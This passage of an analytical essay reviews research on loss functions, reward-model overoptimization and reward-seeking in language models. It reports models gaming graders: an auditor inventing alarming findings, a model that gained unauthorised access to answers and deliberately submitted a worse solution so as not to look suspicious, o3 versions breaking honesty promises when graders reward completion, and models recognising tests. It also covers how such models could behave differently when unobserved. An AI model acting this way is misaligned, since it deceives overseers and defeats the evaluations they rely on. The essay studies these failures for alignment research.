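$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta) \ne y\}\Big],$$

where the bold 1 is 1 if the network $f$ gets the changed image wrong and 0 otherwise. The labels $y$ can all agree with the ideal function, yet the loss has an extra assumption in it, which is that the changed image still deserves the old label.

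Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The paper follows up *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which reported the same problem. The researchers describe the ideal much as the 2022 thread did, as an "oracle" that gives every image its true label or puts it in a garbage class. They then looked for small changes that make people see a different digit. Their program took a test image, found the closest training image of another digit after slight shifts and rotations, and made the test image more like it within the permitted limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

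Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 55 of 100 images when it could change only a few pixels. When it could change every pixel by up to 40 percent of the range from black to white, it succeeded on 37 of 100. The hand-made changes within the same limit succeeded 88 percent of the time.

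Defended networks did badly on these images. On those where the program had changed the digit within the 40 percent limit, an undefended network matched people's answers 51 percent of the time, while five defended networks matched them between 8 and 27 percent of the time. Another network had a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 percent of the test images, no change within the limit could move its answer away from the original label. It matched people's answers on 63 percent of the program's images and 12 percent of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same even in cases where it should change.

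For at least 88 percent of the hand-made images, some permitted change makes careful readers see a different digit, and the loss counts their new reading as an error. The ideal function would therefore score at most about 12 percent on this measure, while the certified network is guaranteed at least 87 percent. No function could beat the ideal one on the plain cross-entropy of earlier sections, but this loss penalises the function the user wants, even though every label in it is correct.

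Comparing $f(x+\Delta)$ with the right label for the changed image would fix the problem, but a developer who could compute that label wouldn't need the network. A better measure of "small" would also fix it, since the problem comes from counting a change to 20 well-chosen pixels as small. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always agrees with the oracle is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If two images of the same digit always counted as closer than two images of different digits, you could store one clean example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example.

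Such a network can still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST images are centred and cleaned up, so the training set need not contain two similar images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues point out that features nobody would use to define a digit can predict it in such data. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and small changes don't disturb it. When they also shifted and rotated the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended one. They expect the same trade-off in photographs. Some defences for small colour photographs aim to resist changes big enough to turn one kind of object into another.

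I take these results to favour the first view on the main point, because the damage came from departing from the ideal function, not from minimising a loss that matched it. They are more awkward for the third view. "Ignore small changes" is the sort of partial requirement that people feel sure about, and the clerk's version, which moves a scan by two pixels, is safe. But the version that limits the change in each pixel is wrong, even though it looks like a harmless generalisation of the clerk's.

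### When the right judgement is too expensive

The clerk can label a digit in a second. Other users trust a judgement that takes too long to make often, such as an expert's verdict after a day spent studying a plan. Reinforcement learning may need millions of verdicts, so the developer collects a few thousand, trains a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict them, and uses its predictions as the reward. Even if every collected verdict is perfect, the reward model will be wrong in some cases, and the system being trained gets more reward by finding outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

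Suppose the reward model is accurate except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the highest possible score. If the developer checks 1,000 random answers against the expert, there is a 90 percent chance that the check will include no such answers. A system that generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest score will pick a worthless one about 1 percent of the time. A system that picks from 100,000 answers using the same reward model will almost certainly pick a worthless one.

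A digit reader mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't choose its scans. If its labels come from another network, it may copy that network's mistakes, but it can't select images that cause them.

The usual remedy is to keep collecting expert verdicts on the system's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. This works when bad outputs do little damage before an expert reviews them. It fails if the system can work out a high-scoring plan internally and carry it out once, with irreversible results. Developers can also penalise outcomes unlike anything in the training data, or keep the system close to an earlier version of itself. Both methods help, but they add a preference for familiar outcomes that the user never asked for, and some unfamiliar outcomes are good.

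Current language models can search for what a judge scores highly. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked models to write instructions for a poem generator, and a second model scored the poems against hidden criteria. In one run, Anthropic's Fable 5 started at an average score of 3.3. It tried several styles, isolated the features that raised the score, ran counter-tests, and finished at 6.19 on new topics. That closed 91 percent of the gap between instructions written without seeing the criteria and instructions written with them, and it used fewer than 500 of the 1,000 scores it was allowed. Raising the judge's score was the assigned task, so the run is evidence of ability but not of bad intent.

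Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when training a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they rewarded each investigation separately, either with a score for how concerning its findings were or with a pass or fail on models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, though they also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. The final auditor, built on the small model Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their overall measure.

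An advocate of the first view can accept all this and still say that the expert's judgement captures what the user wants. But inheritance fails, and the earlier error estimates don't cover this failure because they assumed that the images in use come from the same stream as the test images, whereas a system that searches creates its own stream. Turner's conclusion that we should not build systems that care about a grader's output addresses the danger more directly, provided that developers can control what a system comes to care about. Rosu and Wang's success is some evidence for a more modest policy of improving the judge until it is good enough for the amount of searching the system does.

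### Acting to lower the recorded loss

The digit function offers no protection against a system that plans to keep the recorded loss low, as in Turner's second warning. The function determines the right label for each image but doesn't restrict who can write to the computer's memory. Overwriting the recorded loss would work better for such a system than reading digits, and anyone able to restore the true value would threaten its plan.

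To behave like this, a system would have to represent the record, be able to affect it, and choose its actions for that purpose. A plain digit classifier does none of these things, since it only turns pixels into probabilities. But some AI agents can access the files and programs that determine their scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is far from seizing a register for all time, but the model was clearly taking the process that scored it into account.

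### Whether trained models follow their grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure how far models do this in general. This is hard because a model that aims to do what its developers intend and a model that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They therefore look at cases where the grader rewards something else, and define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

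To change those beliefs, they made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise a test and behave as the testers seem to want. Then they gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

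The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made the earlier version more honest than it was without them, probably by drawing attention to honesty. But that can't explain why the two copies of the later version behaved so differently.

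On 14 other coding evaluations, the researchers used beliefs about trivial style preferences, such as whether the grader likes double quotes. The later versions sided with the grader more often, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Conflicts that did not involve a grader showed little or no such trend. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

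These results count against Turner's 2022 expectation that reinforcement learning would rarely produce systems that pursue reward, and they fit the 2025 revision. They also give some support to the people in the thread who wanted the loss to match what users want, since a model that follows its grader will do whatever the grader rewards. But even a perfect grader would not solve the problem, because a model that pursues approval would score as well as a well-intentioned one. Training would therefore not favour the well-intentioned model, and the two could behave differently later, when the grader is absent or mistaken.

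The experiments did not test whether any model would tamper with a loss register. The definition also covers both a model that behaves well because it works out what a good grader would reward and one that does what its grader rewards to protect some other aim.

The effect also doesn't appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why the results differ, but the result favours Turner's original picture for at least one model, and it shows that this kind of training doesn't always make a model follow its grader.

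### Why varied training might matter

One possible explanation is that the two models practised on different ranges of tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy model, notes that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation in training. The post therefore examines when training would favour thinking about the grader over skills that are useful on only one task.

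Let $p$ be the chance that the model thinks about its grader on a given attempt, $a$ its average reward when it does, and $b$ its average reward when it doesn't. Its overall average is

$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.01, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.4. If $p$ and $b$ each depend on an adjustable number through the usual S-shaped curve, the push towards thinking about the grader is $p(1-p)(a-b)$, or about 0.002. The push towards improving the ordinary skill is $(1-p)\,b(1-b)$, or about 0.24, which is about 120 times as strong. On a single task, the ordinary skill may well catch up before the model thinks much about its grader.

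With more tasks, the two pushes can become equal. This takes 120 tasks if thinking about the grader carries over from every task to every other and ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The post's hypothesis is therefore that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If enough honest skills are like arithmetic, variety will strengthen them too. The toy model also assumes that every attempt either involves thinking about the grader or doesn't, but real reasoning can't always be sorted this way.

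Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this approach into a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. The aim is to help developers address the root cause of misaligned traits. Turner recommended similar research in the chisel essay.

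Such pressures may also favour motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a larger family of motives that do well in training, including reward-seeking, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can sometimes make good motives do nearly as well in training, for instance by telling the model that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't go against its instructions.

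The main worry about Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proposal is that its certificate assumes a model's average loss on the test examples reflects its average loss on the same kinds of input in use. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recognise their setup as a test, and that GPT-5.5 responded by writing the code users would prefer instead of following the stated grader. A model like that could meet all 120 requirements and behave differently once it believed that nobody was scoring it. A digit reader can't do this, because it can't tell from a scan whether anyone is checking the answer.
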